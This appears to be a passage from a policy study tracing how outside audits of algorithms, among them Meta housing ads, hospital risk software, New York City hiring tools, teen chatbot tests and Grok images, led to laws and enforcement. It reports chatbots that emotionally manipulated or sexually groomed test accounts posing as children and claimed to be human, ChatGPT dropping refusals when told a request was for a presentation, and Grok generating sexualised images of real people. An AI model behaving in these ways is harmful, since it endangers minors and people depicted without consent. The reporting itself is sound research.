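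The system periodically compares the people who have seen a housing advertisement with everyone eligible to see it, using surnames and postcodes to estimate race. If the two groups differ, the system adjusts the advertisement's bids to win more auctions for people in under-represented groups. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the difference within 10 percentage points for 91.7 per cent of the housing advertisements covered when measuring sex, and for 81 per cent when measuring race. If half the eligible audience for an apartment were women, an advertisement within that limit would have an actual audience that was 40 to 60 per cent women.

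This remedy closely fits what Ali and colleagues measured, though the department could have reached the same remedy from HUD's charge. The case scores 5 because the government enforced an existing rule and skipped the bill stage. The case started under one president and ended under the next.

### A forecast of cost used as a measure of need

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined software that hospitals use to find patients who need extra help, such as a dedicated nurse. They had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital, including the software's inputs and scores and the patients' later health.

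The software left race out of its inputs. It predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year, and the hospital treated that as a measure of how sick the patient was. But less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, about $1,800 a year less in this hospital, partly because Black patients have worse access to care. So a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. Among patients in the top 3 per cent of scores, whom the software enrolled automatically, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients.

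To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the cut-off were equally sick in both groups. This raised the Black share of those enrolled from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Changing the algorithm's target from cost alone to a mixture of cost and health reduced the excess illness among Black patients by 84 per cent.

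Within days of publication, New York State's financial and health regulators sent a letter of inquiry (level 2) to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum made the software. They told the company to either show that the product did not discriminate or stop using it, citing state laws that already prohibited discrimination.

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 already banned discrimination by health providers that receive federal money. In 2024 the federal health department issued a rule that explicitly applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". From May 2025 providers must also make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination.

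The study was part of the research that made bias in medical algorithms a recognised problem, but the rule's duties fit a different finding better. The main example in the department's 2022 proposal was a kidney function formula that used a patient's race as an input and made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were. Optum's software did not use race as an input, so a hospital could search for the tools that the rule describes and never examine the software. The general ban would still apply if someone else proved the bias.

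The rule scores 4. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down its gender identity provisions but left the section on decision tools in place.

### Speed, reach and durability

The table counts time from each audit's first publication.

| Audit | First public body to take formal action | Strongest result | Reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Wisconsin Supreme Court, 7 weeks | Idaho's disclosure law, 34 months | Pretrial risk scores in one state | Sets no limit on error gaps |
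| Facebook housing ads | Washington's attorney general, 21 months | Federal settlement, 68 months | Meta's housing advertisements nationwide | Court supervision due to end in June 2026 |
| Health-risk software | New York's regulators, within days | Federal rule, 54 months | Most American health providers | Officials can repeal it or leave it unenforced |

The federal case against Facebook, brought under existing law, took five years and eight months, twice as long as Idaho's legislation, but it did not depend on a policy window. Congress had already decided in 1968 that racial discrimination in housing was a problem for government and had written the remedy, so HUD and the Justice Department had to show only that the facts fitted the prohibition. They did not have to wait for an election or persuade a committee chair to hold a hearing, and the case could continue after the news coverage ended.

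The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, warns that broad audits can become box-ticking exercises when nobody has defined the harm. It contrasts them with regulators' inspections of software, which aim to find out whether a company has broken a clearly stated standard. One of its examples is the Australian competition regulator's case against the hotel-comparison site Trivago. The regulator had the site's ranking algorithm examined and used the results to show that Trivago was misleading customers about which deals were cheapest, a practice consumer law already prohibited.

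No comparable standard applied to COMPAS. American law forbids deliberate racial discrimination in criminal justice, but a gap in false-positive rates does not prove intent, and no statute made the gap itself unlawful. An auditor with such a finding usually has to go to a legislature with a draft bill that specifies the error rate and the largest acceptable gap.

Politics also affects the enforcement of existing law, because officials choose which cases to bring. Claims about skewed delivery or a badly chosen proxy often rely on disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice with unjustified unequal effects can be illegal even if nobody intended them. The Supreme Court accepted that doctrine for housing in 2015. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, so the same finding may now have a better chance with a state attorney general or in a private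 lawsuit. The Facebook settlement offers those plaintiffs limited help, because Meta settled before a judge decided whether skewed delivery breaks the Fair Housing Act.

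## Turning a finding into a legal test: New York City's hiring law

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial software. Its Local Law 144 covers automated tools that score or sort people applying for jobs or promotions. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, and must publish a summary of the results. The law sets no limit on the gap between groups, so an employer can publish very unequal results and keep using the tool.

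### How the bill changed

Hiring software is harder to audit from outside than face recognition, because usually only the employer and the vendor know who applied and whom the tool rejected. Much of the public concern came from individual cases. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) gives the example of a tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". The law's text does not cite any study. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, trace the law to the city's troubled attempts to open its own algorithms to scrutiny, including the task force of 2018 and 2019. Groves (2024), in *Code & conduct*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, credits pressure from campaign groups for the law.

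Council member Laurie Cumbo introduced the bill in early 2020. It originally placed the audit duty on the companies that make hiring tools, but the final law placed it on employers and employment agencies. Most employers lease their tools, so they and the auditors they hire usually cannot examine the model or its training data. The council passed the bill on 10 November 2021, and the mayor let it become law without signing it.

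The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection settled the detailed rules in April 2023, after two drafts and two public hearings. Crowell & Moring's *NYC Updates Proposed Rules & Announces Public Hearing* (2023) reported that the start date had slipped from 1 January 2023 to 15 April. It later slipped again, to 5 July.

The most important change was to the definition. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the department's rules, a tool does so only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A company that weights the software's score and a recruiter's rating equally needs no audit unless it uses the score to overrule the recruiter, but a company that gives the score 51 per cent of the weight does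 need one. One of the people Groves interviewed blamed the narrower scope on "quite heavy lobby from the larger employment companies".

### Calculating the impact ratio

The department took its calculation from the federal guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. The auditor divides the number of people selected in each group by the number who applied, which gives the group's selection rate, and then compares the rates:

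impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

The table shows an example from the city's rules, in which software screens résumés and chooses people for interview.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate (%) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7 | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50.0 | 0.97 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49.0 | 0.95 |
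| Two or more races | 213 | 96 | 45.1 | 0.87 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 41 | 18 | 43.9 | 0.85 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 119 | 52 | 43.7 | 0.85 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 43.6 | 0.84 |

Every ratio is above 0.8, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule. If it had selected nine fewer Black applicants, their ratio would have fallen just below 0.8, but the employer could still have used the tool. In another of the city's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit" and Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. The rules require the employer to publish that figure but not to act on it. Other employment discrimination laws still apply.

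The auditor must also calculate ratios for men and women, and for each combination of sex and race. Some of these groups are so small that a single selection changes the ratio substantially. In the résumé example, the software selected seven of the 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90, and one fewer would have lowered it to 0.68. The rules therefore let auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, as long as they publish the group's numbers and explain the omission. This is statistically sensible, but it mostly affects Indigenous groups. Wright and colleagues found that published audits omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, and most of those were for Indigenous groups.

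Missing information about applicants is a bigger problem. The résumé example leaves out 250 people because their sex or race was unknown. Suppose none of them gave a race and their racial mix matched everyone else's, so about 38 were Black. If the software had rejected all 38, the ratio for Black applicants would have been 0.77 instead of 0.84.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) applied this reasoning to employers' and vendors' published audits. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Where an audit gave the number of such applicants, the researchers calculated how low each ratio could be. If all of these applicants belonged to the group in question, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If they had the same mix of race and sex as the other applicants, which is more realistic, 28 per cent could have been.

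The audit has a different flaw when a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them. The auditor calculates what share of each group scored above the median for all applicants, whatever score the employer requires. In a hypothetical case, 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and they are 16 men and four women, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

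### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, a few months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Only 11 employers had posted both. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

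The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such tools, some may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition, and some may have hidden an audit or posted it where nobody could find it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the others the law covers.

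The audits that employers published were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed in the Ada Lovelace Institute's project said that many tools, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold an audit. Wright and colleagues put the law's maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help a federal regulator or a rejected applicant win a much larger case.

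Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all. In 53 per cent of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result, because one audit can contain more than 20 ratios and a single low one is enough for the audit to be counted. The two studies also covered different periods.

The audits were poor. More than half reported a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate, as the rules require. About 16 per cent used test data instead of data from real applicants, which the rules allow when an employer has too few records. At least one auditor made up applicants' scores with a random-number function, which will show little bias whatever the software does.

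### Enforcement by complaint

The department waited for complaints before investigating employers. An applicant can't easily complain about software without knowing that the employer used it or how much weight its score carried.

The state comptroller's office reviewed the department's first two years of enforcement and published its findings in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises them. The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. They also rang the city's 311 line with test complaints about hiring tools, and the line misdirected 75 per cent of the calls, which never reached the department.

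The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. These changes could expose bad audits, but they leave the law's definition of a covered tool unchanged, so an employer can still avoid the law by giving the software's score less weight.

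The law scores 4 on the outcome scale. In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action, and the comptroller's findings give little reason to think they missed one.

### Colorado tries a stronger duty

In May 2024 Colorado passed a law that went much further than New York City's, which only required employers to report a gap. Colorado's law would have required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. Users would also have had to carry out impact assessments.

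Colorado's law never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026 after heavy criticism from industry. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it in federal court, and that the court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026. Lowenstein Sandler reported that the state's attorney general had no plans to enforce it that summer because a replacement was on the way. President Trump had also issued an executive order against state AI laws. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the replacement to recommendations from a bipartisan committee formed amid concern about overregulation. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May.

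| | New York City, 2021 | Colorado, 2024 | Colorado, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Hiring and promotion tools that outweigh other criteria | High-risk AI systems | Automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people |
| Duty to prevent discrimination | None | Reasonable care | Dropped |
| Required testing | Yearly independent bias audit | Impact assessments | Impact assessments dropped |
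| Other main duties | Publish results, notify applicants | Manage risks | Give notice, keep records, provide human review |
| Status | In force since July 2023 | Repealed before taking effect | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit might delay Colorado's new law.

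Opponents of the 2024 act had two years between its signing and its planned start to organise, sue and wait for a friendlier federal government. New York's weaker law survived a similar series of delays, perhaps because employers could accept it.

### How the issue became partisan

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied why some early state AI laws won votes from both parties and others did not. They surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and followed the debates over AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado.

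Similar shares of Republicans (70 per cent) and Democrats (76 per cent) called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. But 67 per cent of Democrats chose formal regulation, compared with only 38 per cent of Republicans, most of whom preferred lighter oversight. In the legislatures, bills about transparency and privacy drew support from both parties, while debates about racial fairness tended to divide them.

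In 2019 Illinois legislators from both parties voted to require employers to tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later the legislature considered an amendment requiring employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires if they relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview. A small group of Republicans voted against the amendment, even though it had no enforcement mechanism. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on party lines, with insurers on one side and civil-rights and consumer groups on the other.

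The pattern had exceptions. Colorado's restrictions on face recognition won some Republican votes in 2022, after six academics testified in favour and the technology's users were divided. Both parties supported Idaho's law on risk scores, which had help from the American Bail Coalition, a trade group whose members lose business when courts use the scores to release defendants without bail.

The survey is weak evidence about legislators in general, because only about 2 per cent of those invited took part. The case studies cover only bills that passed, so they can't show which arguments defeat a bill. But the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), an interview with the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi, is consistent with both. Across 181 state bills from 2018 to 2022, Democrats were more supportive of those that protected consumers, and neither party dominated the rest.

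This makes things difficult for anyone with a demographic error study, since the finding is about race or sex. A sponsor can gain votes by presenting it as a problem of secrecy, but the bill is then likely to require disclosure and set no limit. Idaho's sponsors did this in 2019. Colorado's legislature did something similar in 2026, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported that the version without the duty to prevent discrimination had broad support from both parties.

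### Does a weak audit do harm?

Critics say that weak mandatory audits lead to "audit-washing", in which a superficial test makes a poor system look respectable. During the Illinois debate, Representative Flowers argued that a law requiring only notice might give employers cover to use AI without addressing discrimination.

New York's audits provide some support for the charge. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that said its audit ensured that its screening features were free of any bias, though the published version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Early news reports said the law required companies to prove that their software was not sexist or racist, but the law has never required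 this.

In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) also warn that auditors without agreed standards may give false assurance. They propose fixed public criteria, accredited auditors and published results. Most of them work for BABL AI, which conducts audits under the New York law, so they have a commercial interest in the practice surviving. Under their framework, auditors mainly check evidence that the company has produced instead of testing the system themselves, though they accept that direct testing may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping.

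Supporters reply that a weak duty can be strengthened once it exists. One of Groves's interviewees, who sells preparation for these audits, compared the law to "the first pancake", which usually comes out badly but improves the later ones. The law gave auditors a common test, and some companies adopted wider checks on their AI that they might otherwise have skipped. A few employers stopped using the tools in New York, although nobody knows whether the people who replaced the tools discriminate less. The published audits also gave Gerchick and colleagues the evidence for their criticism.

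The record so far only modestly supports this reply. Illinois moved from requiring notice to requiring reporting within two years. But New York City's commitments since the comptroller's review concern enforcement, not the missing limit, and Colorado replaced a strong duty with a weaker one. A weak law is most likely to improve if it produces evidence of its own failures. New York's does so only in part, because the audits that employers never publish may be the most revealing.

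### Warning signs in a draft law

A narrow definition is the easiest flaw to spot before a bill passes, especially if it depends on how the regulated company describes its own decisions. Wright and colleagues suggest defining the tools by their function instead, so that a law would cover any system that turns job seekers' data into a score or ranking. Employers could not avoid such a law by changing how much weight they give the tool's output. A law could also require companies that claim an exemption to file a short statement, which would give the regulator a list to check.

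Enforcement that relies on complaints works badly when people cannot see that they have been harmed. Groves recommends giving regulators the power to inspect companies and demand documents, and enough staff to use it. Drafters also need to compare the fine for hiding a bad result with the penalty a company risks by publishing it. If publishing carries the larger penalty, some companies will hide the result.

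Outsiders also need access to the results. New York has no central register of audits, and some employers or auditors replaced the old audit with the new year's at the same web address, erasing the earlier figures. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the regulator, which would publish them all in a standard format and keep the old versions. Even a complete register would contain only what the auditors chose to report. Cen and Alur (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024) point out that the New York rules leave open how auditors get access to a tool and what evidence they should collect. Auditors may also exclude periods of an employer's data if they disclose the choice. To check whether they chose favorable months, a researcher would need the underlying records, which the law gives outsiders no right to see.

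## Test results and identified victims: chatbots and sexual images

In 2025 and 2026, outside groups tested chatbots that teenagers had confided in before killing themselves, and an image generator that altered photographs of women and children to show them in bikinis. The alleged victims of these products were already in the news, unlike most people rejected by hiring software. Officials were presented with the test results and the victims' cases at about the same time, so it is hard to say what effect the tests had.

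### Adults posing as children

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after becoming attached to a bot on Character.AI, a service where users invent characters for others to chat with. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In December, a Texas family's lawsuit alleged that another bot had hinted that a boy should kill his parents for limiting his screen time. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had kept discussing suicide with him instead of getting him help. OpenAI denies responsibility. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and several others.

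Meanwhile, child-safety and campaign groups were testing chatbots through accounts for invented children. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media for parents, worked with Stanford's Brainstorm Lab for mental health on *AI Companions Decoded*, which assesses three companion apps that offer friendship or romance. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British campaign group, described its test of ChatGPT in the post *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025). ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) reports a longer test of Character.AI.

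| Product | Published in 2025 | Testers posed as | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, Nomi, Replika | April | Teenagers | "Unacceptable" for anyone under 18 |
| ChatGPT | August | Three 13-year-olds | 638 of 1,200 replies harmful (53%) |
| Meta AI | August | 14-year-olds | Proper crisis help in about 1 in 5 conversations about self-harm or suicide |
| Character.AI | September | Five children aged 12 to 15 | 669 harmful replies in 50 hours |

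The ChatGPT test had two parts, according to CommBox's *Fake friend*, a summary of the findings. Researchers first used the children's accounts to hold recorded conversations of up to two hours about mental health, eating disorders and drugs. They then sent set prompts repeatedly through the interface that software developers use. Vilcarino (2025), in Education Week, reports 20 prompts for each child, so 60 prompts yielded 1,200 replies, about 20 per prompt. Repetition is useful because a chatbot's answers vary, and a single bad reply could be a fluke.

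ParentsTogether Action tested Character.AI with five child characters based on documented cases, profiles of real children and advice from parents. Emma, for example, is 13, autistic, depressed and lonely. The testers picked ten bots to suit each child, talked to each bot for 15 minutes and gave the child's age within the first five minutes. They dropped bots that gave perfunctory answers and held longer conversations with the other 26. The first round took about 12.5 hours, and the longer conversations took up roughly three-quarters of the testing time. Of the 669 harmful replies, the testers classed 296 as grooming or sexual exploitation and 173 as emotional manipulation, such as a bot insisting that it was human.

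### A leaked rulebook and a Senate hearing

On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal Meta document had allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages. Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the next day.

An outside tester could not have produced that evidence. A test shows what a chatbot does, but the company can call the result an error. The document showed that staff had approved the behaviour. In Deborah Stone's terms, the document supported an intentional causal story, whereas a test alone would have supported an inadvertent one.

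On 16 September Hawley's subcommittee heard from Garcia, Adam Raine's father and another mother who had sued Character.AI. Robbie Torney, who runs AI programmes at Common Sense Media, also testified. *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (Torney, 2025) presented the Raine case alongside transcripts from the group's tests. The lawsuits cited there concerned Character.AI and ChatGPT, so the case against Meta depended on the tests and the press reports. The Washington Post had reviewed the Meta tests and corroborated many of the results.

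Torney also told the senators that Meta had repeatedly claimed to have fixed the problems, but that testers had still drawn harmful replies from its chatbot four days before the hearing. The companies' quick repairs after *Gender Shades* had made it easier to argue against a law, but the second round of chatbot testing weakened that argument.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots the week before, using its power to demand information from companies. The inquiry and the hearing together put the subject at level 2 on the outcome scale.

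### One California bill signed, another vetoed

The tests were published too late to have prompted California's two main bills. State Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1064 in February, but the first of the four tests came out on 30 April. The California School Boards Association's *Social companion bots need stronger safeguards to protect minors* says the bills followed Setzer's death and would address some of the test's recommendations. Garcia was at the state Capitol on 8 April, before the test was released, and The Markup's story about the test, *Kids should avoid AI companion bots under force of law, assessment says* (2025), includes a photograph of her there.

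New York acted even earlier. Its governor proposed a companion-chatbot rule in January 2025, and the legislature passed it with the budget in May. The law requires operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal talk and referring users to crisis services.

The tests were part of the campaign for one of the California bills, though they did not prompt the bills. Common Sense Media sponsored AB 1064. Pluribus News' *Safety group to legislators* reported that the group took the April findings to legislators and called for keeping companion chatbots away from children. The ACLU had also both run tests and drafted legislation in San Francisco.

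Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064 on 13 October 2025. SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to

- tell users that they are talking to software, if a reasonable person might be misled;
- follow a protocol for suicidal talk that refers users to crisis services;
- remind users they know to be minors to take a break every three hours, and take steps to keep sexually explicit images from them;
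- report the number of crisis referrals to the state every year, starting in July 2027.

People can sue for at least $1,000 for each violation that harms them. An earlier version also required regular third-party audits, but the legislature removed that clause.

AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, sexual conversation and certain other harms. Newsom objected that such broad restrictions might end up banning the products for minors altogether.

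SB 243's crisis protocol addresses the one-in-five result for Meta AI, but it addresses the Setzer and Raine cases equally well, so the match is weak evidence of which of them influenced the bill. AB 1064, which failed, depended more on testing. Its standard was what a bot is foreseeably capable of doing, and the obvious way to find that out is to test the bot with a child's account.

Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in late October 2025 (level 3). It would ban companion chatbots for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. The next day Character.AI said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its bots (level 1). The politics were unusually favourable, and even President Trump's December order against state AI laws told officials to leave child-safety laws out of the federal standard they were to propose.

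The tests worked as indicators because they found similar failures across several companies and many invented children. A company can answer a lawsuit about one child by saying that the child was unusually vulnerable or misused the product, but the test results made that answer less convincing. Nobody can measure how much this influenced legislators. In the Schiffs' email experiment, stories and expert information attracted about equal interest, but the senators in September received both on the same afternoon.

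### Do invented children overstate the danger?

The testers chose subjects that were likely to go wrong. The 53 per cent failure rate is for 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and does not cover the far larger number of conversations about homework. When ChatGPT refused, researchers got an answer by claiming that the request was for a friend or a presentation. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* notes that it also often gave useful information such as a crisis hotline, and that OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to steer people who mention suicide towards help. The researchers sent the set prompts through the developers' interface, so a registered 13-year-old using the app might have received different answers.

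The testers can reply that a chatbot that drops its refusal when told "it's for a presentation" would not stop many 13-year-olds. In some of the Character.AI conversations, the bots raised the sensitive subjects themselves, and Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who advised on that test, wrote that the researchers "hardly needed to search" for harms. Real teenagers have also reported problems. In Common Sense Media's national survey, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, about a third of teenage users said that something a companion had said or done had made them uncomfortable.

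The survey answer doesn't settle much, since discomfort could mean anything from a rude joke to a sexual advance. The number of users is a stronger argument. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users of all ages, that is about 1.2 million people. If ChatGPT mishandled these conversations for one in a hundred of them, about 12,000 people a week would be affected, though nearly all other users would never see a failure.

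The critics are right that the percentages don't measure ordinary risk, but a rare failure can still be serious, as the testers argue. Only the companies have the logs needed to calculate the real failure rate. SB 243's yearly reports will include the number of crisis referrals, but not the number of times a chatbot should have made one and didn't.

Scripted tests are better for comparing versions of a product because testers can repeat the same questions. Common Sense Media (2025) found in October that ChatGPT's safeguards had improved, though it still rated the product high risk for teenagers. In November, Common Sense Media (2025) reported that four leading chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide but still missed signs of other mental-health conditions.

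### How many images Grok made

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X, Musk's social network. Around the end of 2025, users began replying to other people's photographs and asking Grok to show the person in a bikini or a sexual pose. Grok posted the resulting images publicly, so outsiders could collect and count them.

AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, published the first estimate on 5 January 2026. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) used Google's Gemini model to sort 20,000 of the images and checked 100 by hand. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate each published a larger estimate on 22 January. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) explain both methods in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

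| Monitor | Images examined | Share judged sexualised | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | 53% (people in minimal attire) | None |
| New York Times | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January, sorted by two AI models with some checks by hand | 41% (women only) | 1.8 million of 4.4 million in nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 at random, from 29 December to 8 January | 65% (men, women and children) | 3 million of 4.6 million in eleven days |

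Sampling error can't explain the gap between 41 and 65 per cent, because it is less than one percentage point for a random sample of 20,000 images. Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions. The newspaper counted only women, and described its figure as conservative. The campaign group also counted men and children, and treated any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the group did not look at the original photographs or the prompts, so some of the three million may show people who had asked for the picture.

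The estimate for children is much less certain. The group found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled that up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. That range doesn't account for mistakes about age, which is hard to judge from a generated picture. Bouchaud, using an earlier week and a narrower category, found 30 images of young people in minimal attire among 20,000.

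These methods work only on public posts. X limited image requests to paying users on 8 January and later blocked requests to put real people in revealing clothing. But Conger and colleagues found that Grok's own app and website still made sexual images in private, where nobody outside the company could count them. Monitors also risk reprisals. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over an earlier study. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that the company blocked research by another group, AlgorithmWatch.

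### British inquiries that began before the big estimates

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to respond, according to Mann's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (2026). It opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The two large estimates were published ten days later, so they could not have prompted it. AI Forensics published its findings on the day Ofcom first contacted X, so they had little time to influence the regulator. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) attributes the decision to "widespread reports" and names no study.

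The later figures could still matter to the case because X must take illegal content down quickly once it knows about it. As of 15 January, after X had announced its restrictions, 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still online, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. That figure relates more directly to X's conduct than the estimate of three million images does.

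The investigation remains at level 2. In October 2026 Ofcom narrowed it to illegal content and said it would decide whether there were grounds for a provisional finding against X. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reported the same month that Reuters had found Grok still making sexualised images of people, even when users said the subjects had not consented. Ofcom could not investigate the separate Grok service for producing illegal images because the Online Safety Act did not cover images made in that way, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*.

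Most of the legal changes in Britain were planned before the Grok scandal, which seems to have sped them up. Parliament had already created an offence of making an intimate image of an adult without consent, and ministers brought it into force in February 2026. On 18 December 2025, before the surge in Grok images began, the government promised to ban "nudification" apps, which remove clothing from photographs. In January 2026 ministers said they would do this through the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before Parliament.

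### The European ban

The scandal had a larger effect in the European Union. In November 2025 the European Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the AI Act and delay parts of it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) confirms that the proposal contained no ban on such tools. On 15 January, a week before the two large estimates appeared, 57 members of the European Parliament from several parties called for a ban, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026).

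The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* reports that the Commission conceded on 11 March that the AI Act did not prohibit systems capable of making such images. That month both the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, added a ban to the Omnibus. The ban's supporters did not have to start a new bill, because the Omnibus was already moving and many governments wanted it for other reasons. In Kingdon's terms, a policy window was open and they had a short amendment ready. The regulation became law in July, about six months after the first monitoring report.

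The recitals in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give the "widespread use" of these systems as a reason for the ban, but cite no estimate and do not mention Grok. Eunews quoted the Center's figures when it explained the Parliament's position, so they were circulating during the negotiations. They probably strengthened a case already based on the pictures and the victims. Testing had a clearer role after X announced its fixes, when AI Forensics found that users could still get around them, much as Common Sense Media had found with Meta.

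The ban applies to systems built to make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. It also covers general systems if such output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Fines reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to Brussels Signal's *European Parliament backs ban on AI sexual abuse images* (2026). A tester who sends the same request 20 times and records how often it succeeds would produce evidence of whether the output is reproducible. The recitals also allow legitimate red-teaming to check compliance with the ban on child abuse material where national law provides a defence, but the test itself could be a crime where it does not.

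For adults, however, the ban covers much less than the monitors counted. It applies to realistic depictions of exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and the recitals exclude partly nude pictures that show neither. Grok typically refused to make nude images but complied with requests for revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. The ban would therefore not cover many of the three million images, including most of the bikini pictures. None of the published estimates shows how many it would cover, because no monitor sorted its sample by the ban's criteria.

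The regulation makes the ban a binding rule (level 4) that applies from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

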